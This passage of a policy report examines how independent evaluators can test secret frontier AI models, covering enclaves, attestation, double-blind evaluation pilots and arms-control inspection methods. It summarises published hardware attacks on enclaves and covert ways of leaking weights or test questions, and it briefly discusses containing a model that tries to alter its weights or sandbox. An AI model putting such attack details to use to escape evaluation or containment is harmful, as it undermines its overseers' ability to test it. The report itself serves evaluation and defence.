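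The British record shows that a government tester can keep its methods private and still be useful to the public. The institute published its success rates, test conditions and setup error for Zero Energy, and it had also disclosed that it couldn't verify OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5. An American agency could likewise publish the model tested, the type of access, the length of the test and whether the model crossed the threshold, without releasing the questions. An adversary might learn from this which models are worth stealing, but that risk seems small for a model whose developer is about to advertise its abilities.

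### Developers from other countries

Foreign developers will sometimes agree to testing at a government site. OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies, let the British institute test their unreleased models. It helps that the two countries are close allies and that the institute is not a spy agency.

A classified American site is unlikely to work for closed Chinese models. It is hard to imagine a Chinese company sending unreleased weights to the NSA, which is studying how well AI can find weaknesses in Chinese networks, and China's draft export controls might also forbid it. CAISI could test DeepSeek's models because their weights are public.

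### Research centres as assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) identifies another weakness in the order. The NSA's director helps set the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch mistakes.

The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are organisations outside the civil service that do long-term research for government agencies. The federation suggests MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities, technical staff and experience with AI and cybersecurity.

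A centre would assess the model, and cleared federal officials would still make the final decision. This resembles FedRAMP, the programme in which outside assessors check cloud services before federal agencies use them. The federation accepts that the extra step would take time and money but thinks both are manageable because the centres already work under Defense Department contracts. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since the order has none.

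The proposal would make the assessor more independent of developers than METR or Apollo Research can be. Because their contracts restrict outside work, the centres don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would test. A centre could also hold the weights and give the NSA only the results, which would make it harder for the agency to use a test copy for anything else. The federation doesn't propose this separation, but it would be a good reason to choose a research centre over the NSA's own premises.

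The centres are much less independent of the government. The Center for Communications and Computing, for example, does much of its work for the NSA, so it would be checking the judgement of its main customer. Lincoln Laboratory or the Software Engineering Institute would be a better choice for that reason, though both rely on the Defense Department for most of their funding. A Chinese developer would probably not trust either one to keep its weights out of the US military's reach.

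## Testing inside a secure enclave

A company that sends its weights to a government facility has to trust the people who run it, and an institute that sends its questions to a company's servers has to trust the company. A secure enclave is meant to let both use a computer without trusting its owner. They still have to trust the maker of the chip, but they can check most of the software themselves.

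### How an enclave keeps secrets

Trask and colleagues explain in their paper on the 2026 pilot that the owner of a computer can cheat a renter in two ways. The owner can read the renter's data, or run a different program from the one the renter asked for and send back false results. Encrypted memory is meant to stop the owner from reading the data, and attestation is meant to expose a switched program.

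Both depend on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip at the factory. The chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can use the certificate to check that a signature came from a genuine chip. If the secret numbers leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys behind its certificates, a fake enclave can pass as a real one.

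When an enclave starts, the chip creates a key for that enclave alone and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops. The computer's owner can still copy the memory but gets only scrambled data, because no software can read the key out of the chip. Software inside the enclave also encrypts whatever it writes to disk.

AI models need a second protected chip, because they do most of their arithmetic on a graphics processor (GPU) rather than the computer's main processor. Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU with these protections. According to Nvidia's 2023 article on the chip, the two processors encrypt the data they exchange, and a hardware firewall blocks all other access to the GPU. The H100 doesn't encrypt its memory, which sits in the same package as the chip. Nvidia considers that memory safe against "everyday physical attack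 tools", which may not reassure an institute whose host is a large company or a state.

The machine's owner switches on the GPU's protections. The H100 also has a mode for software developers that runs programs the same way but with the protections off, so the parties need to check the mode as well as the chip.

### How the parties check the software

Encrypted memory does not help if the program inside the enclave sends the questions out, or if someone can change the program. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that still accepts remote logins, which would let an administrator alter the software after the other party had checked it. An enclave for testing therefore runs a stripped-down operating system with no keyboard, screen or remote login, and its applications can send out little or nothing.

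To let outsiders confirm this, the enclave measures its software as it starts. It computes a fingerprint of each layer, starting with the lowest, before that layer runs. A developer can compute the same kind of fingerprint for a weights file. The chip puts the fingerprints into an attestation report and signs it.

A fingerprint shows only that the enclave is running some fixed piece of software. To find out which one, the institute, or someone it trusts, has to build the software from its public source code and compare the fingerprints. This works only with reproducible builds, in which the same source code always produces exactly the same file. If the published fingerprint belongs to a doctored version, a single honest outsider who rebuilds the software can expose it.

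Each side then checks the report before sending any secrets. The signature must match the manufacturer's certificate, the fingerprints must match the expected ones, and the report must contain a random number that the side has just sent to the enclave. The random number prevents anyone from passing off an old report as new. The report also includes a public key that the enclave created when it started. Each side uses this key to set up its encrypted connection, so the connection leads to the enclave it has just checked and not to another machine with a copy of the report.

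The parties can't check the lowest layers of code this way, because AMD and Intel, which make the main processors, don't publish the source. The parties have to trust those layers, but they already rely on the same manufacturer to sign the report, which limits the added risk. Every customer also gets the same code, so the host can't use it to target one evaluator.

Software the enclave doesn't measure is a more practical worry. For example, a settings file that loads after the measurement could change what an approved program does without changing its fingerprint. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concerns the enclaves WhatsApp uses to run AI features on encrypted messages, and advises developers never to trust unmeasured data. The institute should therefore check what the fingerprints leave out, as well as whether they match.

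Attestation can also confirm that the enclave has loaded the weights whose fingerprint the developer published. The approved program can compute the fingerprint as it loads the weights and include it in a signed report. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting held by the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, current methods can prove which model version is running.

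The institute should keep the signed reports. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes commercial services that let customers send encrypted prompts to a model in an enclave. Public logs can preserve the reports and code changes, so an auditor can find out later what ran on a particular day. If someone discovers a flaw in one version of the software, the institute could use such records to tell whether its questions were at risk.

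### From two millionaires to a model test

An enclave by itself protects one customer from a computer's owner, but a model test has two customers who also need protection from each other. Trask and colleagues explain how to add this protection with a standard example from cryptography. Two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short public program that accepts one number from each of them, names the richer one, deletes both numbers and shuts down. Either of them can start the program in an enclave, because neither can see inside or change the program once it is running. Both check the attestation report before sending their balances.

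The poorer millionaire still learns from the answer that the other has more. If one of them could repeat the comparison with made-up balances, 30 rounds would be enough to work out the other's balance to the nearest dollar, for any balance up to $1 billion. An enclave protects only what the agreed program doesn't reveal, so the company and the institute have to agree on the number of runs as well as the program.

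Unlike the millionaires, the two sides also have code to keep secret: the company's inference code and the institute's marking code. If each side hides its code, neither can tell whether the other's code would leak its secrets.

Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code. The hidden parts are still built from ordinary operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, found in open-source libraries such as PyTorch. The enclave checks that they use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data over a network or write it somewhere from which it could leave. The institute then knows, without reading the inference code, that the code can't send the institute's questions to the company.

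The list gives the company less protection from hidden marking code, because that code produces a result that is supposed to leave the enclave. The code could use ordinary arithmetic to disguise a few of the model's weights as test scores. Trask and colleagues want the evaluator's list to exclude operations that leak the model's secrets, but such a list would probably also exclude the arithmetic that the marking needs.

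A limit on the size of the result would help more. A single percentage with two decimal places has about 10,000 possible values, so it can carry only about 13 bits, less than two characters of text. The company would presumably want nothing else to leave the enclave. But the institute may need the model's full answers so that its experts can grade them, and a set of long answers has room for much more hidden data. If the answers leave, the company should insist that they come straight from the model and not through any hidden grading code.

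### A double-blind evaluation, step by step

A double-blind evaluation is a test designed for mutual privacy. PySyft, OpenMined's software, manages the exchange of code and approvals. With PySyft, the biology test would go as follows:

1. The company gathers its weights and inference code, the institute gathers its questions and marking code, and both confirm that they want to run the test.
2. One of them rents a machine and starts the enclave.
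3. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation report and checks it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side uploads a mock version of its secret material, such as a fake model or a set of invented questions. The other side downloads the mock and uses it to write and debug its code.
5. Each side uploads its real material and its code, with any secret parts of the code blacked out.
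6. Each side reads what it can of the other's code, and the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations. Both sides then approve the code or refuse.
7. If both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever side they agreed should have it. It then shuts down.

In the 2024 trial, the real material went into the enclave only after both sides had approved the code. This order seems safer because a party that rejects the code has not yet exposed anything.

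The party that starts the enclave can also turn it off, but gets no other privileges. A company hosting the biology test could therefore stop it halfway. It couldn't read the answers, so it wouldn't know whether the test was going badly, but stopping it would still make an institute with only a week of access lose valuable time. The contract should entitle the institute to another run if the host shuts the enclave down early.

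The approval step gives the company more power than the off switch does. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, note that OpenMined's arrangements have always let the model's owner approve or refuse every research question. Even if the company can't see the institute's biology questions, it can see that the code tests whether the model helps with weapons, and refuse to run it. Beers and Toner suggest legislation requiring companies to cooperate with important research. Without such a law, the company can refuse a test even if the enclave would keep it secret.

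### The 2024 trial

The 2024 trial used GPT-2 and five rows of public biology data in place of real secrets. Anthropic and the UK institute each ran a server that held its own material and a mock version of it. The enclave was on a third machine in Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and one H100 GPU.

A researcher at either organisation could write test code using the mock versions and attach rules for how the enclave would use the real material and who would get the result. Both organisations then reviewed and signed the code. They could also consult a log of all activity in the project. Microsoft and Nvidia verified the attestation reports, but according to Trask and colleagues' account of the trial, the parties could have chosen someone else to do this.

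The trial exposed more than the later design would. It showed the institute the model's architecture and let Anthropic read the institute's evaluation code, according to Beers and Toner. OpenMined now accepts that the trial missed the main goal, because neither organisation used the enclave to protect anything confidential.

Beers and Toner report that the evaluation took under two hours once the model and dataset were in the enclave. Trask and colleagues give a shorter time, probably for a narrower part of the work. The participants, all on one call, needed 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, approve and run the computation. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

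Beers and Toner concluded that larger models would require a lot of engineering, but that the fundamental research problems had been solved. They work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which OpenMined thanks for early funding and support of PySyft. OpenMined's own team was more cautious, warning that the timing of messages between many GPUs working together could reveal secrets about the model, and called for research on this.

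### The 2026 pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind tests with real secrets on both sides. AVERI ran the first one, using questions from MLCommons, an industry group that maintains AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI safety institute followed with its own questions, designed to draw out content that would be harmful specifically in Singapore.

The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, fast model that Google had released in 2025. Anyone could already use it, but its weights were secret. Google loaded the weights into an enclave on its own cloud, with an Intel processor and one H100, whose 80 GB of memory is far too little for the largest models.

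AVERI's questions came from the reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark. No model had ever processed them, and the suppliers who wrote them had signed nondisclosure agreements. The questions covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted them before sending them, then decrypted the model's answers, which its staff graded. The full answers therefore left the enclave, although in the general design only summary scores do.

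The pilot showed that a large developer and an outside evaluator could agree to put real secrets into the same machine. Its results are harder to assess because Trask and colleagues, who all work for organisations that took part, don't report scores, timings or the number of questions. They describe AVERI's test in some detail but say almost nothing about how Singapore's test went.

They are more open about where the pilot fell short of their own design:

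- **Hidden code.** Google's inference code used some proprietary operations that don't exist in open-source libraries. The team decided that replacing them would take too much engineering, so nobody outside Google could inspect all the code or check all of it against an approved list. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it.
- **The operating system.** Google publishes the source code and the expected fingerprints, and outsiders have validated the process that builds the software. But that process also uses private signing keys, so AVERI could not rebuild the operating system and confirm the fingerprints for itself.
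- **The attestation report.** The evaluators relied on Google's services to sign and verify it.

Google developed the model, owned the machine and verified the evidence about what the machine was running. Isaac and colleagues wrote in the announcement that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". More accurately, Google would have had to cheat to see them.

That is still a real improvement on sending the questions through an API, where an ordinary logging mistake could put them into training data. An MLCommons prompt mainly needs protection from this kind of accident, so the pilot's safeguards may well be enough for a public benchmark. Secret questions about biological weapons need stronger ones, because a government has to consider that someone at the company might try to read them. An institute in that position should ask for an operating system it can rebuild and a verifier the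 developer doesn't own. Both seem achievable, since neither party owned the attestation services in the 2024 trial, and Trask and colleagues say they will revisit these weaknesses.

Google's own secrets were at less risk because the weights never left its cloud and AVERI had no way to log in to the machine. This makes the arrangement attractive to developers, which may help it spread, but other companies could come to expect to always be the host.

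Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could help with tests of dangerous cyber abilities, because if a model tried to alter its weights or its sandbox, the fingerprints would no longer match and the enclave would stop. This seems too optimistic, since the enclave measures software as it loads. A later change would not affect a report the chip had already signed, as in their example of the administrator who logs in. The enclave would have to keep measuring itself throughout the test, and they don't describe a way to do that. The lack of a network connection is a better reason to think an enclave could contain a model, but it would also prevent any test in which the model needs the internet.

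### What slows a test down

Encryption has only a small effect on speed. Trask and colleagues put the loss at less than 5%, but they reported no measurement of their own and cited Nvidia's 2023 article on the H100, whose text doesn't include that figure. Nvidia's engineers wrote that speed stays close to normal when a task requires a lot of computing relative to its input data. They also measured the encrypted link between the main processor and the GPU at about 4 GB per second. At that rate, filling the H100's memory with a model takes about 20 seconds, and the enclave only has to do this once per test.

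Others have since measured the performance loss for language models. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compares three models on an H100 and on its successor, the H200, with the protections on and off. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* covers a much larger model on the newer B300 chips.

| Chip | Model size (parameters) | Loss in tokens per second |
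|---|---|---|
| H100 | 8 billion | 6.9% |
| H100 | 14 billion | 4.6% |
| H100 | 70 billion | None measurable |
| H200 | 8 billion | 8.8% |
| H200 | 14 billion | 6.2% |
| H200 | 70 billion | 2.3% |
| B300 | 397 billion | 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the load |

Zhu and Yin work for Phala, which sells access to models in enclaves, and Nvidia sells the chips, so both had an interest in low figures. But the loss would have to be many times larger to matter. With a 7.5% loss, a ten-hour test would take about 50 minutes longer.

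Trask and colleagues name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. In the 2024 trial, machine time made up only about 4% of the 28 minutes, even though the test was simple, the material was public and everyone was on the same call. A real test would also need approval from lawyers and security staff on both sides. The 2026 paper doesn't report how long approval took at Google, so planners have no good estimate.

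After the 2024 trial, participants asked for something like the lock icon that marks a secure website connection, so that they wouldn't have to study every fingerprint and certificate. Trask and colleagues now describe this as the long-run goal. In the meantime, the parties can save time by using mock versions, which let the institute write its code and the company approve it before the new model is ready. The two sides could also approve a standard program for question sets once and reuse it for later models. The fingerprints would show that nobody had changed the program, so the two sides would only need to review the parts of each new test that were different.

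## How far an enclave can be trusted, and who should house it

Reviewing the code in an enclave achieves little if the machine's owner can read the enclave's memory. In 2025, researchers showed that an owner with cheap equipment could do this on nearly all server processors that offered enclaves. Using an enclave means trusting the company that made the chip and anyone with physical access to the machine, so it still matters who houses the machine.

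### Three roles in one company

The design of the 2026 pilot assumes, as Trask and colleagues argue, that the company running the computer and the company that made the chip would have to collude to read an enclave's secrets. Anyone who thinks such collusion unlikely can trust the enclave. This is reasonable when a hospital rents a server from a cloud company, which has little to gain from the hospital's data and a lot to lose if it is caught reading it.

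The pilot was a harder case because Google was the developer, the cloud company and the verifier. An ordinary cloud company has no stake in the result of a customer's computation, but Google had an interest in both the questions and the score. The chipmakers, Intel and Nvidia, were independent of Google, but the evaluators relied on Google to check Intel's signature. Google could therefore have vouched for a false report without Intel's help.

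Google also controls the firmware that starts enclaves on its cloud. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, Google publishes this firmware as a compiled program without its source code. Outsiders can confirm they are running the file Google intended, but can't easily tell what it does. The engineer concludes that Google could build a back door into any enclave on its cloud, though there is no evidence that it has.

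If a later test used an enclave on Google's own chips, Google would also be the chip maker and could cheat without a second company's help. Isaac and colleagues recommend double-blind tests for highly sensitive evaluations, including those by government bodies. Evaluators doing such sensitive work have the most reason to insist that different companies fill these roles.

### What the attacks needed

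Two research teams published three physical attacks on enclaves in autumn 2025. The most important for model testing is *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), which used second-hand equipment costing under $1,000. Earlier researchers had estimated that such a setup would cost about $170,000. The team extracted the key used to authenticate a machine's attestation reports from a fully updated Intel server. With that key, they could sign a report for an enclave that didn't exist. They also presented another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own and ran AI software unprotected while still passing the attestation check.

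The Battering RAM attack uses an even cheaper device, which costs less than 50 euros according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers led the work. The attacker needs only brief access to the machine. SecurityWeek lists rogue cloud employees, data centre technicians, police and people in the supply chain as possible attackers.

In the table, SGX and TDX are Intel's enclave systems and SEV-SNP is AMD's. DDR4 and DDR5 are older and newer types of memory.

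| Attack | What the attacker needed | Products affected | Manufacturers' replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | Physical access, under $1,000, under 45 minutes | SGX on third-generation Intel Xeon processors with DDR4 | Intel: out of scope |
| Battering RAM, autumn 2025 | Brief physical access, under €50 | SGX on the same Intel processors; SEV-SNP | Intel: out of scope. AMD: out of scope, no fix planned |
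| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Physical access, control of the operating system, under $1,000 | SGX and TDX on later Xeon processors with DDR5; SEV-SNP, including on AMD's Zen 5 chips; Nvidia's GPU attestation | Intel: out of scope. AMD: out of scope, no fix planned |
| Fabricked, 2026 | Control of the host's software, no physical access | SEV-SNP on AMD EPYC processors | AMD: fixes released or scheduled |

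TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes according to the Ritual engineer, but three minutes according to a description quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025).

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both exclude physical attacks from what the companies' enclaves promise to stop. Both companies designed their enclaves for data centres and expect the operator to guard the machines. AMD does sometimes fix flaws it considers out of scope. In December 2025, it released updates for another attack requiring physical access, described in AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. But Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update could change how its current processors encrypt memory. Those processors will therefore stay vulnerable for as long as anyone uses them.

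Schneier, a security expert, objects that an attacker with physical access is exactly what an enclave should protect against. His objection applies to a double-blind test because the host may be the party that wants the secrets. The manufacturers' position makes sense for a customer who trusts the cloud company and worries about outsiders. The pilot used TDX, one of the systems that TEE.fail broke. Trask and colleagues write that a cloud provider couldn't recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory, but the 2025 attacks show that this claim is too strong.

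Some attacks published in 2026 don't need physical access. Tom's Hardware reports that one of them, Fabricked, gave a malicious cloud host full access to an enclave's memory, let it forge attestation reports, and worked every time. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists updates for the affected products. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, published in May, describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, which derive their report-signing keys from it. Updates can often fix software flaws, but attackers can exploit those flaws remotely on many machines. An evaluator should therefore refuse to use a processor without the latest security updates, even in a well-guarded room.

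### Proving which machine answered

Attestation is meant to show which software a server is running, but it doesn't show where the server is, so guarding one machine doesn't help if the secrets go to another. Suppose the British institute and the San Francisco company agree to use a server in a guarded London data centre. Someone who can divert the institute's connection, and who has stolen a signing key from another genuine server, could reply with a forged attestation report from a computer in a garage. The institute would then send its biology questions to that computer.

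*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a fix that uses the identity number in each processor. The machine's owner signs a certificate containing that number, and the evaluator checks that the number matches the one in the attestation evidence. A key stolen from the garage computer won't work, because the manufacturer's certificate ties it to a different number. In tests of a prototype, the extra check took about five milliseconds. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD has one for registered cloud companies.

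The certificate is useful only if the evaluator trusts the machine's owner. Sakurai deliberately excludes attackers who can physically reach the owner's machines. A certificate from Google would therefore prove that the machine was in Google's building, which wouldn't reassure an institute worried mainly about Google.

An alliance called Proof of Cloud offers a more independent check. Its members can send witnesses to see where a machine is, and a majority must approve each addition to a shared register. According to the Ritual engineer, such visits aren't practical for a whole cloud. But a model test may need only one or two servers, so the institute could send its own staff to record the processors' numbers.

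### Seals, cameras and locks

Large data centres already have strong physical security. The Ritual engineer describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's. An attack from inside would probably involve several people, any of whom might report it. These are good reasons to think Google wouldn't attack an evaluator's enclave, but the guards still work for Google. An institute with secret test questions about weapons should want some protection that the host doesn't control.

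One option is a tamper-evident enclosure, a case or cage with seals that show when someone has opened it. Both sides should inspect the open machine before sealing it, in case someone has already fitted a device. They should also replace any signing keys that someone could have copied. Intel's processors have a reset that replaces the SGX keys, after which the owner has to issue a new certificate.

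A broken seal shows that someone has broken in, but by then the questions may have leaked. The risk of being caught could deter a company that cares about its reputation, but a leaked weapons question can't be made secret again. A sensor that cuts the power when someone opens the case is better, because the chip destroys an enclave's memory key when the enclave stops. Banks already use devices that erase their encryption keys when tampered with. A similar enclosure would be harder to build for a server full of GPUs, which needs a lot of cooling.

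Cameras let both sides watch for an intruder. Since an attack may take only a few minutes, both sides need a live feed and someone with the authority to stop the test. The cameras should show the machine and every way into the room, but not any screen that displays the test questions.

With joint locks, each side holds the key to one of two locks, so neither can open the enclosure alone. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, uses a similar approach to protect the main signing key for the domain name system. It keeps the devices that hold the key in safes, and can't use them without at least three of the outside volunteers assigned to that site. It also broadcasts live video of the ceremonies in which it uses the key. These precautions can cause delays. In February 2020, ICANN had to postpone a ceremony because a safe wouldn't open. In a model test, a failed memory module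 could stop work until both sides sent someone to unlock the enclosure, so it would be sensible to inspect and seal a spare server in advance.

Published accounts of the 2024 trial and the 2026 pilot don't mention joint locks or seals. For tests with weapons questions, both sides should also prefer a host with no stake in the result, because the host has the best opportunity to steal the other side's secrets, whether those are the institute's questions or the company's weights. After a leak, the institute can write new questions at considerable cost, but the company can't take back its weights. This helps explain why developers want to host.

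The largest cloud companies may not be neutral hosts. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and all three develop their own models. A smaller hosting company, a university or a research laboratory would have less to gain from cheating, but might have weaker defences against outside thieves. The developer and evaluator could add their own locks and cameras at such a site, but they would need to check that its guards and network security were good enough to protect the model's weights. They could also borrow an idea from arms control and let the evaluator pick the server at random from a larger stock, which would make it harder for anyone to tamper with it in advance.

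### Running deeper tests inside the enclave

The institute's probe has to run in the enclave alongside the model, because activations are too large to export under a useful egress limit. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes a "glass-box" design for such tests.

The design adds two parts to an enclave. An "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" gives the evaluator's code signals from inside the model without revealing the weights. A controlled exit limits what can leave the enclave. In the biology test, the institute's probe would use the interface to read the activations from one layer as the model answered each question. The probe would turn them into a score for each answer, and only the scores would pass through the exit.

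Like any egress limit, the exit has to cap the total data leaving over the whole test. A short list of permitted requests is easier for the company to approve, but it may rule out an analysis that the institute thinks of halfway through the test.

The paper also describes three ways to set up the system, which spread trust differently among the parties. The enclave hardware is ready for use, according to the paper, but the interface is only a design and still has to be built and tested. Tlaie and Farrell, who proposed a forerunner in 2025, preferred testing on the developer's premises but considered it unfeasible at the time. Now that Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators onto their premises, a glass-box enclave is most useful for tests in which the evaluator's methods must also stay secret.

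Part of this design has been running since June 2026. Pour Demain, a policy think tank in Brussels, used an enclave from Tinfoil to examine the internals of GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters. The model ran on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, according to *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), published on Tinfoil's website. Pour Demain captured activations with vLLM-Lens, an open-source tool from the UK institute, and demonstrated controls on who could use the system and what information could leave it.

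With the tool in use, GLM-5.1 ran about 33% slower when the enclave's protections were on than when they were off. The slowdown is much smaller in ordinary use, because the main processor then sends the GPU a single instruction per token to replay a recorded sequence of steps. The tool can't read activations during a replay, so the processor has to send the steps one at a time, and each message crosses the encrypted link between the two chips.

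The tool itself adds more time than the encryption. In one comparison, a task took 0.445 seconds with neither the tool nor the protections, 1.567 seconds with the tool alone, and 2.168 seconds with both. At that rate, a two-day test would take almost ten days. McCann-Sayles and Verma think changes to the tool could recover some of the lost time.

The prototype shows that this kind of analysis can run on a very large model in an enclave. It doesn't show that a developer would accept the controls for a secret model, because it used GLM-5.1, which anyone can download. The tool also supports only a small part of what researchers can do with a model's internals, according to its creators' introduction, *vLLM-Lens*.

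Another design, "auditor in a box", puts an open-weight language model in the enclave to do the checking. Both sides sign a plan that states what the model may read, what it should look for, and what may leave the enclave, such as a single yes or no. For example, the model could search the company's training data for the institute's questions without either side seeing the other's files. A public demonstration runs in a real enclave, but it doesn't yet keep the two sides' data apart, and nobody with a strong reason to cheat has tested it. Because both sides can download the model, either could practise writing text that misleads it.

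### From one processor to thirteen

At one byte per parameter, the weights of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example take up 1 TB. The Google pilot used a single H100 processor with 80 GB of memory, so the weights alone would need at least 13 H100s. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and engineers usually divide a model evenly across processors, so 16 H100s in two servers would be more realistic. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone would need 25.

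Newer chips reduce the problem. Each H200 has 141 GB of memory, so an eight-GPU server has 1,128 GB, enough for the example's weights with 128 GB left over. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 survey, called scale the central limitation of GPU enclaves and stated that they didn't yet support work across several GPUs. Pour Demain's prototype shows that eight GPUs in one server can now work together in an enclave, though the clusters that train leading models have far more GPUs.

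Using several GPUs creates new places to attack. One of Nvidia's protected modes for multi-GPU servers does not encrypt the data moving between GPUs. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, confirms that an attacker with physical access could compromise this data, but adds that the equipment for reading the link may be hard to get because Nvidia's technology is proprietary. A locked and sealed server would also help protect the link.

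With two servers, the parties have to check attestation reports from both and encrypt the connection between them. If each server held half the weights, a thief who broke into one server could take half the model and might also be able to read the questions. Trask and colleagues plan to try clusters of many servers next, with encrypted connections and software that hides the model's architecture.

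The analysis tool vLLM-Lens has already run outside an enclave on Kimi-K2.5, a model with one trillion parameters. It ran across four servers, and a full evaluation took about four and a half minutes. But the published pilots haven't shown that an enclave spread over several servers is safe, so a developer with a very large secret model should still ask to see a rehearsal with a public model of the same size.

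### American chips and a Chinese developer

A Chinese company with a closed model would have another reason to doubt these enclaves, because Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American and the certificates that prove a chip is genuine lead back to them. The Chinese company's engineers would also struggle to check the design themselves. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of Nvidia's GPU enclaves, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

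China's government has already voiced suspicions about American chips. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had any.

The assumption that the cloud company and the chip maker won't collude is weakest when one government has power over both. The Ritual engineer suggests that American authorities could order a cloud company to divert an enclave's traffic and a chip maker to hand over keys. With the traffic and the keys, they could set up a fake enclave that passed every check. The engineer calls part of this speculative, because it depends on manufacturers retaining the root secrets of the chips they sell. Sakurai says more directly that the manufacturer knows either the signing key or the secret behind it.

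The engineer's example of a legal power is the national security letter, a demand for records that can come with a gag order. This is probably the wrong power, because these letters cover only certain kinds of records, such as customer details. Washington would need another legal basis, perhaps foreign intelligence law, but a Chinese developer might not find that distinction reassuring.

If the test moved to a non-American cloud, one of the two companies would no longer be under direct American control, but the certificates would still come from the United States. The test could instead use server processors from Hygon, a Chinese company, which have their own enclave system. But an American or British evaluator would then have to trust Chinese certificates, and China's intelligence law requires companies to assist the state.

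Running the test on both American and Chinese chips would help with only part of this. If the two machines gave different results, the parties would know something was wrong. But both machines would hold the weights and the questions, so either could leak them. Secure multi-party computation could instead split the secrets so that neither machine ever had all of them, but it would probably be far too slow for a large language model.

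Purpose-built hardware might eventually work better. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that would assure both sides that only the final result of a test could come out. The Trustless TEE Initiative aims to develop enclave chips whose designs outsiders can inspect. One part of that work is a four-year programme, so planners can't rely on it for a test in 2027.

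For now, a Chinese developer would do better to rely less on certificates and more on control of the machine. Its staff could carry the weights to a server that both sides had inspected, load them by hand and keep the server off all outside networks. A stolen signing key would be of little use because there would be no connection to divert, and a hidden back door would have no easy way to send anything out. Both sides would guard the room, check the small results file before it left, and watch the disks being destroyed afterwards. The developer would still be taking a risk with American chips, but an attacker would have to get past the developer's guards to exploit it.

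## Inspection procedures from arms control

A server that two distrustful sides guard together would be new to AI testing, but states have developed procedures for inspecting each other's secret weapons sites on similar terms. The inspector wants to confirm one fact, such as whether a container holds weapons plutonium, and the host wants to reveal nothing else. Several of these procedures would suit a test in which a developer brings secret weights and an institute brings secret questions. Others depend on properties of warheads and chemical plants that a file of weights doesn't have.

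### Managed access to chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets detailed rules for entering a hostile host's site. The convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a "challenge inspection" on the other's territory. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the site can be one that the host never declared. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and cannot be citizens of the accusing or accused state.

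The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country. The two sides can negotiate the site's boundary, but the host has to let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival. Inside, managed access lets the host protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The host can put papers away, cover equipment with shrouds, log off computers, and limit sample analysis to the presence or absence of certain chemicals. It can also use random selective access, in which the inspectors enter only a set number or percentage of the buildings but choose which ones.

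A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern some other way. It might lift part of a shroud, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. Inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods they find acceptable, and can't keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

A contract for an AI test could likewise require a company that refuses access to offer a substitute. The published terms for embedded evaluators let some of them report a refusal but don't appear to require the company to offer an alternative. Under a rule like the convention's, a company that wouldn't show the institute its training data would have to suggest another way to answer the institute's question. For example, it could let the institute's search program run on the data and report only the number of matches.

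Random selective access would also work well for a developer's records. Suppose a company has 10,000 transcripts of its model at work, and the model misbehaves in 20 of them. If the evaluator picks 500 at random and reads them, it has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one of the 20. If the company picks the 500, the evaluator may see none. The company should first give the evaluator a fingerprint of the whole collection, so that the company can't remove the bad transcripts before the draw.

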